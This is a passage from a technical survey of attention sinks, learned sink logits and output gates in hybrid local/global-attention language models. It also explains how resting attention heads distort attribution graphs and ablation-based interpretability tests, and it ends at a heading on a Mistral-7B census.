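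The extra key with a value of zero is similar to a sink logit, except that its score is a dot product with the query, so it can vary between queries, whereas $s$ is constant. Gu and colleagues also found that an added key with only a few trainable dimensions could absorb a lot of attention, which makes it plausible that a single number would be enough.

They then fixed the added key's value at a nonzero length. The value pointed along a single dimension in one series of models and was spread equally over all dimensions in the other.

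| Value of the added key | Sink on the added key | Sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Length 1, one dimension | 70.03 | 0.06 | 3.72 |
| Length 5, one dimension | 44.43 | 3.71 | 3.72 |
| Length 20, one dimension | 1.51 | 25.88 | 3.71 |
| Length 1, all dimensions | 69.74 | 2.15 | 3.72 |
| Length 5, all dimensions | 27.99 | 5.93 | 3.72 |
| Length 20, all dimensions | 0.00 | 11.21 | 3.73 |

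As the added key's value vector grew longer, the heads stopped attending to that key and the sink returned to the first token. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model cannot easily cancel the effect of a long value vector, so it learns to direct the attention to the first token instead. This is strong evidence that a default target needs a small value vector as well as a key that attracts attention, because the added key was trainable in every run and only its value differed.

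The validation loss hardly changed in any of these runs. If the added null option is useless, a full-attention model can turn the first token into a sink instead. Heads in a local layer can't do this for most of a long text because the first token is outside their window, so a null option should matter more there.

### The sink logit in a hybrid model

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tests this in models that mix local and global layers. MiMo-V2-Flash is an open model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active per token. It has 39 local layers with a 128-token window and 9 global layers, and uses the same kind of sink logit as gpt-oss. The architecture description applies the sink formula to "each attention head" without distinguishing local layers from global ones.

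Before building it, Xiaomi compared four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Each one trained on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. The table gives the scores on the five benchmarks for which Xiaomi reports all four versions:

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Hybrid, window 128, no sink logit | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
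| Hybrid, window 128, sink logit | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| Hybrid, window 512, sink logit | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

With a window of 128, the sink logit raised the average of the five scores from 41.2 to 43.1. The all-global model averaged 41.8. Most of the gain came from MMLU and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The logit made no difference on GSM8K, where the hybrid without it also beat the all-global model. Xiaomi reports one score per version, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

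The comparison lacks an all-global model with a sink logit, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from solving a problem specific to windows. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with and without a sink logit, and describes no sliding window in any of them. The logit raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 points, but at 1 billion parameters the whole gain came from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which the standard model had scored below 50%. The evidence for a general benefit is therefore thin, and Xiaomi's gains were larger, at 3.4 points on MMLU and 3.7 on BBH. A benefit specific to local layers is the more likely explanation, but a direct comparison would be better evidence.

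Xiaomi also did not train a hybrid with a window of 512 and without a sink logit, so the experiment cannot confirm whether the logit matters less at that size. It plausibly does, because attention spread over a larger window averages out more of the tokens' differences, and more queries can see the first token.

The two hybrids with a sink logit did equally well on the general benchmarks, but not after further training on longer texts:

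| Attention | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER, 32,000 tokens | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid, window 128, sink logit | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Hybrid, window 512, sink logit | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The larger window did much worse on three of the four tests. Xiaomi hypothesizes that a small window makes local layers handle nearby text and global layers handle everything else, while a larger window makes this division less clear.

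*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this with experiments on smaller hybrid models, which alternate global layers with local layers of various window sizes. The global layers did almost all of the long-range retrieval. When the window was 2,048 tokens, the retrieval heads formed later in training, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the local layers already supplying most of what the model needs to predict the next token.

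In their models, the 2,048-token window was the clear outlier, and the differences between window sizes shrank with more training. It is uncertain whether Xiaomi's gap would also have closed with more training, because its test models were trained on more text than any of these smaller models but far less per parameter. Neither explanation involves the sink logit, so the weak long-context scores at 512 are not evidence against it.

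### When the first token stays within reach

MiniMax tested the same sink logit and decided not to use it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each query attends to 16 blocks of 128 tokens. The current block is always included, and a small additional network picks the others from the whole preceding text, so a query can reach the first token at any distance. The network selected the first block with high probability in all layers and heads, even when nothing forced it to.

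Lai and colleagues added a sink logit to every head of a pilot model with 16 layers and about 10 billion parameters. In some heads the logit absorbed most of the resting attention, but in several others it absorbed little and the first token still received a large share. The logit did not consistently improve the model's perplexity on four sets of texts from agent tasks, such as software engineering. The team left it out of the final design because it added parameters and complexity and did not remove the first-token sink.

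The extra parameters can't have been a serious problem, because the pilot model needed only 512 of them for 32 heads in each of 16 layers. Complexity is a better reason, because models usually compute attention with fused GPU routines such as FlashAttention, and the standard versions have no place for the extra term. The sigmoid identity makes it possible to work around this. FlashAttention already calculates the LSE, so *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* runs the standard routine and then multiplies each head's output by $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}-s)$.

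It is not surprising that both sinks survived in MiniMax's model. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, its exponentiated score and $e^s$ both affect the output only by enlarging the softmax denominator. Moving attention from one to the other leaves the output and the loss almost unchanged, so training does little to favor either. DeepSeek-V4, another model with a sink logit, also directs substantial attention to its first token, according to the same paper.

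This also explains how MiniMax and Xiaomi could reach opposite decisions. MiniMax's heads could always attend to the first token, so the sink logit was redundant. In Xiaomi's local layers, nearly all queries could not attend to the first token. The two tests differ in other ways, including model size and scoring method, but the results are what we would expect if a sink logit helps mainly when the first token is unavailable.

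### Output gates

Another way to quiet a head is to multiply its output by a number that the model calculates directly from the current token. In the simplest version of gated attention, the head's output is

$$h_t = \sigma(x_t \cdot w_g)\; W_O \sum_j \tilde{A}_{t,j}\,v_j$$

where $x_t$ is the vector that the attention layer reads from the residual stream at position $t$, and $w_g$ is a trained vector for that head. Qwen3-Next uses a finer version with a separate gate for each dimension of the head's output.

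*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* points out that sinks and gates have the same mathematical form. Both multiply each head's ordinary attention output by that head's own sigmoid factor. The following table extends the comparison to the other null options and to local-layer queries that can no longer attend to the first token. $\mathrm{LSE}'$ leaves out the first token, and $k_*$ is the added key in the experiments of Gu and colleagues.

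| Mechanism | Output scale when the first token is visible | Output scale past position $w$ in a local layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-token sink | $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}'_t - z_{t,1})$ | 1 |
| Fixed 1 in the denominator | $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t)$ | the same formula |
| Added key with a value of zero | $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t - q_t\cdot k_*/\sqrt{d})$ | the same formula |
| Learned sink logit | $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t - s)$ | the same formula |
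| Output gate | $\sigma(x_t\cdot w_g)$ | the same formula |

Only the first-token sink stops working when the token leaves the window. The other mechanisms work at any position.

Sinks and gates respond to different things, although the paper describes the correspondence between them as close. With a sink logit, the output scale depends on $s$ relative to the LSE, and therefore on how well the visible tokens match the query. A gate depends only on the current token's vector. Suppose a head attends to earlier mentions of the current name. A gate can open whenever the current token is a name, but it can't depend on whether the name occurs earlier in the window unless a previous layer has written that into the residual stream. If there is no earlier mention, an open gate passes on a mixture of unrelated tokens, while a sink logit keeps the output small.

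The gate can silence a head even when it has found a strong match, for example if the match is useless at that point in the sentence. A sink logit can do this only if the query lowers all its scores. The gate also doesn't depend on the number of visible tokens, so it does not weaken in global layers as the text grows.

In the paper's training runs, neither mechanism was clearly better. These are the average accuracies over ten benchmarks with the usual training objective:

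| Parameters | Standard attention | Sink logit | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

The paper concludes that gated attention performs best at all sizes, but this holds only for models trained with an additional loss that encourages all heads in a layer to be equally active. Without this added loss, gated attention performed best only at the smallest size, where it also had the worst validation loss of the three models.

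Sliding windows directly motivated a gate in modded-nanogpt, a public project that competes to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. In a model with short windows, the start token is out of view for most queries, so heads cannot use it for a no-op. The project's pull request 117 therefore added a sigmoid gate to each head's output. The gate takes little compute because it reads only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The project measures success by training time, so the change shows that its developers found the gate worthwhile, but it doesn't show where the heads attended without it.

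### How much attention the gpt-oss sink absorbs

There appear to be no published figures comparing how much attention the sink logits of gpt-oss absorb in local and global layers. The closest measurement is in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, which averages $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}-s)$ for each head of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b over 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In both models, a small group of heads had high averages and many had low ones, and the averages were more uneven in the larger model. The paper presents these results as heat maps and does not compare local and global layers.

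It found the same uneven pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which has no explicit null option, and in Qwen3-Next, which has gates. Therefore, although a sink logit or a gate gives heads a cleaner way to be idle, it does not seem to make them less idle.

The heat maps provide limited evidence about windows because they use GSM8K problems. These are short, so many queries in a local layer with a window of 128 tokens could still attend to the first token.

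Two papers differ on whether gpt-oss also has first-token sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* says that models with a sink logit show no first-token sink, and plots examples from texts of about 2,000 tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found that first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b appear in alternate layers. The two findings would be compatible if the plotted examples come from local layers, where most queries in a text of that length cannot see the first token.

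If the global layers keep a first-token sink, the logit's share understates how inactive their heads are. Suppose the logit absorbs 40% of a head's attention and the first token takes another 50%. The output scale $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}-s)$ is then 0.6, which suggests a fairly active head, but only 10% of the attention goes to tokens with informative values. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends counting both shares in such cases. In a local layer past position $w$, the window excludes the first token, so the total is just the logit's share.

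## How attention at rest distorts attributions through heads

Interpretability researchers often trace a model's output back to the tokens and components that contributed to it. The usual methods take each head's attention weights as given, so a head that attends to a token because it matches can look the same as one that attends to it by default. This does little harm when the default target is a first token with a value near zero, but it matters more in a local layer past position $w$, where the default target may be an ordinary token or a learned sink logit.

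### Attribution with fixed attention weights

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace each feed-forward sublayer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate the sublayer with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it writes to the residual stream. At a single token position, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector.

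Contributions from other positions have to pass through attention heads. Let $u$ be the encoder vector of the feature under study. With the attention weights held fixed, token $j$ contributes

$$c_{t,j} = A_{t,j}\,(u \cdot W_O v_j)$$

to that feature through one head at position $t$. The factor in brackets is the token's projection, which measures how far its value points in the target direction after the output matrix. Summed over all visible tokens, the contributions equal $u \cdot h_t$ exactly, so the method assigns everything the head writes to some token.

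This is still standard practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes the attention patterns but keeps the OV circuit attached, which removes the softmax and normalisation nonlinearities and makes the remaining computation linear. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention as a constant, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the per-head, per-token formula to help label features automatically. Much of this work relies on *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) that builds an attribution graph for a given prompt. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens and outputs, and its edges are the contributions between them.

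The following numbers show how much depends on the projection:

| Token | Attention weight | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default target with a value near zero | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Default target with an ordinary value | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| Token with relevant content | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The attention map is the same for both default targets, but their contributions differ 15-fold. If the default target's value is near zero, the relevant token contributes more, despite having one eighteenth of the attention. A default target with an ordinary value contributes almost eleven times as much as the relevant token.

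### The BERT gradient test

An early test for no-op attention, in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), measured the projection rather than the weight. The test used BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator token that ends each part of the input. Most inputs had 128 tokens, so a token that occurs twice would get about 1/64 of the attention by chance. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator.

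Clark and colleagues suspected that attention to the separator was a no-op and computed the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. Changing how much BERT attends to the separator would therefore hardly affect its output.

If each weight can vary independently, this gradient is

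$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{t,j}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} \cdot W_O v_j$$

which is the projection from the attribution formula with the loss gradient in place of $u$. The test therefore finds default targets whose values have little effect on the loss. It would miss a head that falls back on a token with an ordinary value, because that token's gradient can be large even when the head has nothing relevant to read. In a local layer, a small gradient is good evidence of a no-op, but a large one is not evidence of reading.

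### Default targets that look like retrieved tokens

Suppose a head's query matches the subject of a sentence, and the head gives the subject an attention weight of 0.9. If the subject's projection is 0.3, it contributes 0.27. If nothing matches and the head gives the same weight to a comma with the same projection, the comma also contributes 0.27, so the two edges have the same value in the attribution graph.

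The comma's edge is correct in that the comma's value did reach the target feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the head selected the comma for its content. This mistake is a real risk in Gemma 4, where image sinks supply most of a head's output in the layers where those sinks are strongest.

The size of such an edge can also change with the length of the prompt. In the small-image test by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest image token in Gemma-4-E2B lost two thirds of its share of the question's attention. Its share of the attention on the image barely changed, from 37% to 35%, so the loss came mostly from the image as a whole receiving less attention. If the token's projection stayed the same, its edge would shrink to a third of its size, even though the question had not changed.

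### A constant output assigned to a token

A default target's contribution often has a part that is the same whichever token the head attends to. Write each value as $v_j = \mu + \delta_j$, where $\mu$ is the head's mean value over many texts. In ordinary attention the weights add up to one, so the total contribution is

$$\sum_j A_{t,j}\,(u\cdot W_O v_j) = u\cdot W_O\mu + \sum_j A_{t,j}\,(u\cdot W_O\delta_j)$$

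The first term works like a bias. Fixed-attention attribution has no separate node for it and divides it among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, so most of it goes to the default target.

In the example with an ordinary value, suppose 0.28 of the projection of 0.30 comes from the mean and 0.02 from the token itself. Of the total contribution of 0.27, the bias accounts for 0.252 and the token for 0.018, which is the same as the default target contributes when its value is near zero. Researchers can give the bias its own node without changing the total, but they first have to estimate $\mu$ for every head.

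*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this effect in a full-attention model. It describes a pipeline that explains attribution graphs automatically, applied mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The pipeline uses individual feed-forward neurons instead of transcoder features. It attributes a neuron's activation to an input token by multiplying the token's embedding by the gradient of the activation, with the attention patterns frozen. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start token. The paper suggests a link to the attention sink, because these neurons depend on attention for information from other positions.

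Many small contributions adding up could explain why the start token gets most of the attribution even though its value is near zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and Barbero and colleagues found a strong first-token sink in 46% of them, or about 470. If each contributed 0.018 with the same sign, the total would be about 8.5, as much as 28 heads that contribute 0.3 each. A neuron in a later layer also has more such heads below it, which would explain why the start token's share is higher there. This is a rough illustration, because the contributions may partly cancel and Arora and colleagues do not report them head by head.

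The start token's value vector is the same in every text, but its contribution can vary with the attention weight. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found three heads in early layers of GPT-2 where it does. These heads attend most to the start token at 90% to 100% of positions, with a weight that depends on the current token's position. A linear model predicts this weight from GPT-2's position vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.996. The heads thus write position information by varying how much of a fixed vector they add.

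Fixed-attention attribution assigns this output to the start token, although the information comes from the query. Later heads appear to use this information. When Adler and colleagues removed the position signal from a group of five heads that includes these three, the loss rose by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same directions from other heads. They found no such group in Gemma-2-2B, whose rotary position encoding keeps absolute positions out of the values.

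### A head that does not read leaves no node

With a learned sink logit, the visible weights add up to $r = \sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t - s)$, which is less than one. Let $\tilde{c}$ be the contribution that the head would make with ordinary attention. The contributions of the visible tokens then add up to

$$\sum_j c_{t,j} = r\,\tilde{c}$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $\tilde{c} = 0.3$, the head contributes 0.03 and withholds 0.27. The attribution graph contains only the 0.03, spread over the visible tokens. This is the head's entire contribution, because the sink logit has no value vector and writes nothing. But if the target feature is inactive, part of the reason is the withheld 0.27, which no node or edge in the graph represents.

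A first-token sink with a value near zero leaves an equally faint edge, but the attention map still shows a weight of 0.9 on the first token. For a head with a sink logit, the map shows only weak weights on ordinary tokens. If the plotting software rescales each row to add up to one, those weights no longer look weak, and the resting head looks like one that reads. Software that recomputes the weights with an ordinary softmax would also overstate every contribution by a factor of $1/r$, which is ten in this example.

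The sink logit also complicates the bias correction. The constant part of the output becomes $r\,(u \cdot W_O\mu)$, which rises and falls with the match between the query and the window, so a fixed bias node would be wrong for most queries. Output gates have a similar problem. If the attribution holds the gate fixed along with the attention weights, the graph doesn't show what closed the gate.

### Does excluding the start token help?

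Arora and colleagues leave the start token out of all their input attributions. This is reasonable for Llama 3.1 8B, since most of what they remove is probably a bias. Excluding the start token would also discard a signal like the one in GPT-2's position heads, but such signals may be rare in models with rotary position embeddings.

In a local layer past position $w$, a head gives the start token no weight, so excluding that token removes none of the head's direct resting output. That output is still counted as a contribution from ordinary tokens. In a model with both layer types, the exclusion therefore corrects attributions only in the global layers.

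This could bias one of Arora and colleagues' measurements if researchers repeated it on long texts in a windowed model. In Llama, after excluding the start token, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They conclude that later neurons depend on more distant context. In a windowed model, heads that attend by default to ordinary tokens far back in the window would add to this apparent dependence, even if the neurons used no information from those tokens.

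Excluding more tokens is not a good solution, because it would also remove some attention that retrieves useful information. A comma may be a default target for one head and carry a summary of the clause for another. The image sinks in Gemma 4 are also parts of a real image.

This problem does not seem to have affected published attribution graphs for Gemma, because their prompts are short. According to its PyPI page, the *circuit-tracer* library computes the direct effect of each input token, which in principle includes the start token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, an online viewer, has an example for Gemma-2-2B with 11 prompt tokens, including the start token. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses the instruction-tuned version of the same model to judge generated code, and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers, and the local layers' window of 4,096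 tokens is far longer than any of these prompts.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 from prompts with images. It freezes the attention softmax and makes every token embedding a node. Gemma 3 normally turns an image into 256 tokens, so one image and a short question fit well within its 1,024-token window. These graphs therefore cannot show how the attributions change once the start token is outside the window.

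Longer prompts would take more compute, because every additional token adds feature nodes. *CodeCircuit* already caps its graphs at 8,192 feature nodes, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* attributes from only the 7,500 most influential ones.

### A baseline for each type of token

An alternative to excluding tokens is to subtract what the head would normally write. Adler and colleagues compute such a baseline, which they call a mean field. From a large text collection they estimate two quantities for each head. $W_{st}$ is the average attention that a query of token type $s$ (the word "the", for example) gives to type $t$ when $t$ is present. $\mu_t$ is the average value of type $t$, including the output matrix. For a particular text, the predicted attention and output are

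$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\mu_t$$

where the sums run over the types in the text. This is the version for types that occur only once. The difference between the actual output $h$ and the prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$h - \hat{h} = \sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\,v_t + \sum_t \hat{A}_t\,(v_t - \mu_t)$$

The first part comes from unusual attention and the second from unusual values. Here $v_t$ is the actual value in this text, again including the output matrix.

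Adler and colleagues do not apply this split to attribution graphs, but it also works for a single edge. In the earlier example with a contribution of 0.27, if the head usually gives this type of token a weight of 0.85 and the type's average projection is 0.28, the expected contribution is $0.85 \times 0.28 = 0.238$. Unusual attention adds $0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$ and the unusual value adds $0.85 \times 0.02 = 0.017$, so only 0.032 of the edge is specific to this text.

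Used this way, the baseline would have two weaknesses in windowed models. First, Adler and colleagues estimated it on inputs of 512 tokens, where every query in Gemma 2 can attend to the start token. Second, past the window, the formula only scales up the expected attention to the remaining types, so if a head attends to a substitute sink instead, its resting attention would appear unusual. Researchers would need a separate baseline for queries past position $w$.

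The other weakness is that the overall score ignores vector length. Adler and colleagues measure a head's deviation as one minus the cosine between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. A sink logit multiplies the whole output by $r$ and leaves its direction unchanged, so the score is the same whether the head writes at full strength or at a tenth of it.

### The mean-field survey of Gemma 2

Adler and colleagues ranked all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B by their deviation from the mean field, averaged over token types. They do not separate local from global layers. In Gemma 2's released code the first layer is local, so with layers counted from zero, as they count them, the even-numbered layers are local. Sorting the heads in their published lists this way gives:

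| Heads | In local layers | In global layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with the highest deviation | 7 | 8 |
| 15 with the lowest deviation | 8 | 7 |
| Induction heads among the highest 15 | 2 | 2 |

Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The even split suggests that the two layer types contain similar proportions of context-sensitive heads. The four heads with the highest deviation are all in global layers, but with so few heads this could be chance. Because the inputs were an eighth as long as the window, the survey can't show what the local heads do when the start token is outside the window.

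The survey contains a clear example of a head at rest. Head 0 in layer 15, a global layer, has the strongest induction behaviour in the model, but it ranked 203rd of 208 when Adler and colleagues measured deviation separately for each occurrence of a token in ordinary text. Ordinary text rarely repeats itself in a way that triggers the head, so the head's output is almost always what the mean field predicts.

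However, a head can have low deviation without being at rest, because it can do nearly the same thing in every text and still have a large effect. In GPT-2, four of the six most predictable heads were among the eight that mattered most to the mean field's predictions of how token vectors change from layer to layer.

### Chains of resting edges that look like a relay

In a stack of local layers, information from beyond the window can arrive only in steps. With Gemma 3's window, each step covers at most 1,023 tokens, so three steps cover at most 3,069 tokens.

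Suppose token $j$ passes information to token $m$, which passes it to token $k$, which passes it to the current token $t$. With fixed attention, and leaving out normalisation, the contribution along this path is

$$A^{(3)}_{t,k}\,A^{(2)}_{k,m}\,A^{(1)}_{m,j}\;\, u\cdot M_3 M_2 M_1\, x_j$$

where $M_i = W_O W_V$ for the head in step $i$ and $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector of the distant token. The formula has the same form when all three heads are resting. If heads at $t$, $k$ and $m$ each fall back on a line break about a thousand tokens earlier, the graph contains a path from the distant text to the output, and it looks as if the model had carried information forward.

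A first-token sink cannot produce such a chain, because no later content can pass through it. An ordinary token in the window can attend to earlier tokens, and its value is usually large enough to pass on some of the signal. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.27, as in the example with an ordinary value, about 0.02 is left after three steps, compared with 0.000006 if each step multiplies it by 0.018. Arora and colleagues keep neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of the target, so a path that carries 2% would pass a similar threshold.

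A path through an intermediate token is a relay only if that token holds information specific to the distant text. If every line break passes on nearly the same vector, the path carries the average line-break vector and no information about the text before it.

Where an intermediate token attends is one kind of evidence about whether it relays information. Clark and colleagues argued that BERT's separators don't act as relays, because they gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. A separator that collected information about its part of the text for other tokens to read should attend broadly over that text. In a local layer, a line break that mostly attends to itself or to other line breaks is a similarly poor candidate for a relay.

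The intermediate token's value provides further evidence. If the token is a relay, its value has to differ from the average for its type, and the mean-field split measures this deviation. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on four kinds of prompt, averaged over heads. The last two columns add up to the deviation.

| Prompt | Deviation | From unusual attention | From unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|
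| Repeated random tokens | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Five worked examples of a task | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary text | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Unusual attention is a poor sign that a head is reading useful information, because it is high even on random tokens, which contain none. Unusual values vary more clearly with the task and are highest for prompts with worked examples, where tokens in one example can use information from the others.

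*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) shows that information is relayed this way in the same model. In prompts with several worked examples, later examples take in information from earlier ones, especially the one immediately before. Causal interventions showed that this information includes the task and what its inputs and outputs look like. A circuit that let information flow only between selected positions explained at least 90% of the model's performance. However, such prompts probably fit inside Gemma 2's window, so the model could also have attended to the earlier examples directly.

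An unusual value is necessary for a relay but not sufficient, because a line break's value may reflect the preceding paragraph without any later layer using it. Confirming a relay requires an intervention, such as changing the distant text and checking whether the output changes.

### Attributing the attention scores themselves

All these problems arise because the attribution leaves out what determines the attention weights. Lindsey (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic, who had frozen attention patterns in their earlier attribution graphs, introduced a way to decompose attention as well. It uses the fact that a score is a product of the query's vector and the key's. If each of the two vectors is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

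$$z_{t,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_m\sum_n \alpha_m\,\beta_n\,(W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K f_n)$$

Here $\alpha_m$ and $f_m$ are the activation and vector of feature $m$ at the current token, $\beta_n$ and $f_n$ are those of feature $n$ at token $j$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. The formula leaves out the rotary position encoding, which would add a rotation between the query and key sides. It also leaves out any part of the vectors that the features do not capture.

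In an induction head, the largest pair would link "the current token is X" to "the previous token was X". For a default target, we expect the largest pairs to involve something nearly all queries share. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's first-token sink loses more than half of its attention without the query bias. The pairs could therefore distinguish the comma from the subject in the earlier example, even though the two have identical edges.

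But a score alone does not explain a weight. Softmax depends on differences, so the useful quantity is a comparison between two visible tokens:

$$\log\frac{A_{t,j}}{A_{t,i}} = z_{t,j} - z_{t,i}$$

A default target can get a weight of 0.9 with a modest score if every other token scores lower. Looking only at the feature pairs behind its own score would miss this.

With a sink logit, the corresponding comparison is between a token and the null option. The null option's share of the attention is $1-r$, and

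$$\log\frac{A_{t,j}}{1-r} = z_{t,j} - s$$

A token gets more attention than the null option only if its score exceeds $s$. When the head reads from a token, researchers can point to the features that raised that token's score above $s$. There may be no particular features that explain why a head stays at rest, because this happens when none of the 128 tokens in the window scores high enough. An attribution graph could represent this with a node for each head and position that holds the value of $\mathrm{LSE}_t - s$.

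Work on attributing attention scores is at an early stage. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. Scores are high when a query and a key align in these components. Arora and colleagues mention score attribution as a possible addition to their pipeline but have not yet studied it for neurons.

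According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page, Complete Replacement Models from a team at Fudan University add a separate type of node for attention to the graph, and the site can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. That model has full attention in every layer, so its graphs cannot show what happens when a sliding window cuts a head off from the start token.

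## How to test whether a windowed head is resting or reading

Fixed-attention attribution can give the same edge to a comma that a head attends to by default and to a subject that it retrieves information from. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect. The result depends heavily on what they change, and some common interventions make a token that holds no information look essential.

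### What each intervention removes

Researchers can intervene on the token a head attends to or on the head's output. Masking the token shifts its attention weight to the other visible tokens, as evicting it from the cache does. Zeroing the token's value vector removes only its contribution to the head's output. Zeroing the head removes the whole output, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and swapping replaces it with the head's output from another prompt.

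In this example, a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one token and 0.1 to the rest of the window. A token's projection again measures how far its value points in the direction that a later feature responds to, and it averages 0.28 across the rest of the window. The head either rests on a start token with projection 0.02, rests on a comma with projection 0.30 because the start token is outside the window, or reads a subject with projection 0.80. The table shows how much each intervention changes the head's contribution to the feature.

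| Intervention | Resting on the start token | Resting on a comma | Reading the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original contribution) | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.748 |
| Mask the token | +0.234 | −0.018 | −0.468 |
| Zero the token's value | −0.018 | −0.270 | −0.720 |
| Zero the head | −0.046 | −0.298 | −0.748 |
| Replace the output by its mean | 0.000 | −0.018 | −0.468 |
| Swap in the output from another prompt | 0.000 | −0.036 | −0.630 |

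For mean ablation, the example assumes the head rests in nearly every text, so its mean contribution is 0.046 where it can see the start token and 0.280 where it can't. For swapping, it assumes that in the other prompt the head rests on the same start token, rests on a comma with a projection of 0.26, or reads a different subject with a projection of 0.10.

Masking the start token changes the contribution by five times its original size, although the start token supplied only 0.018 of it. The change comes from the ordinary tokens, which receive the freed attention when the weights are renormalised. The same renormalisation made Llama 2 collapse under a plain window. A researcher who saw only the drop in performance could easily conclude that the start token carries important information. Masking the comma changes almost nothing, because the tokens that receive its attention have similar values.

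Zeroing wrongly makes the resting head look important because it removes the constant, bias-like part of the comma's contribution, which later layers learned to depend on. Mean ablation and swapping keep that constant. In this example, they are the only interventions that change the reading head a lot and both resting heads very little.

But mean ablation needs a mean taken over comparable positions. If half of the averaged positions can attend to the start token and half can't, the mean is 0.163, and using it shifts the output of either resting head by more than 0.1. Queries past position $w$ therefore need their own mean, as with the mean-field baseline. Swapping needs a prompt with different content, because a head that reads the same fact in both prompts shows no change.

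*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares removing tokens with and without rescaling the remaining weights, which gives a general rule for masking and zeroing. Let $M$ be the share of attention on the tokens that remain, $\mu_S$ the weighted average of their values, and $\mu_T$ the same average for the removed tokens. The size of the change in the weighted sum of values is

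$$(1-M)\,\lVert \mu_T\rVert \ \text{ without rescaling}, \qquad (1-M)\,\lVert \mu_T-\mu_S\rVert \ \text{ with rescaling}.$$

Masking a token therefore changes a head's output more than zeroing its value does whenever that value is closer to zero than to the average of the other values. This is usually true of a first-token sink, but not of a comma.

One intervention can disturb a head more than another does, yet change the model's answer less. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) intervened on the start token of a model that controls a robot. On average, masking the token disturbed the attention layers more than zeroing its value did, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations. A test of whether a head is resting should therefore measure both the head's output and the model's answer.

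### The Mistral-7B census

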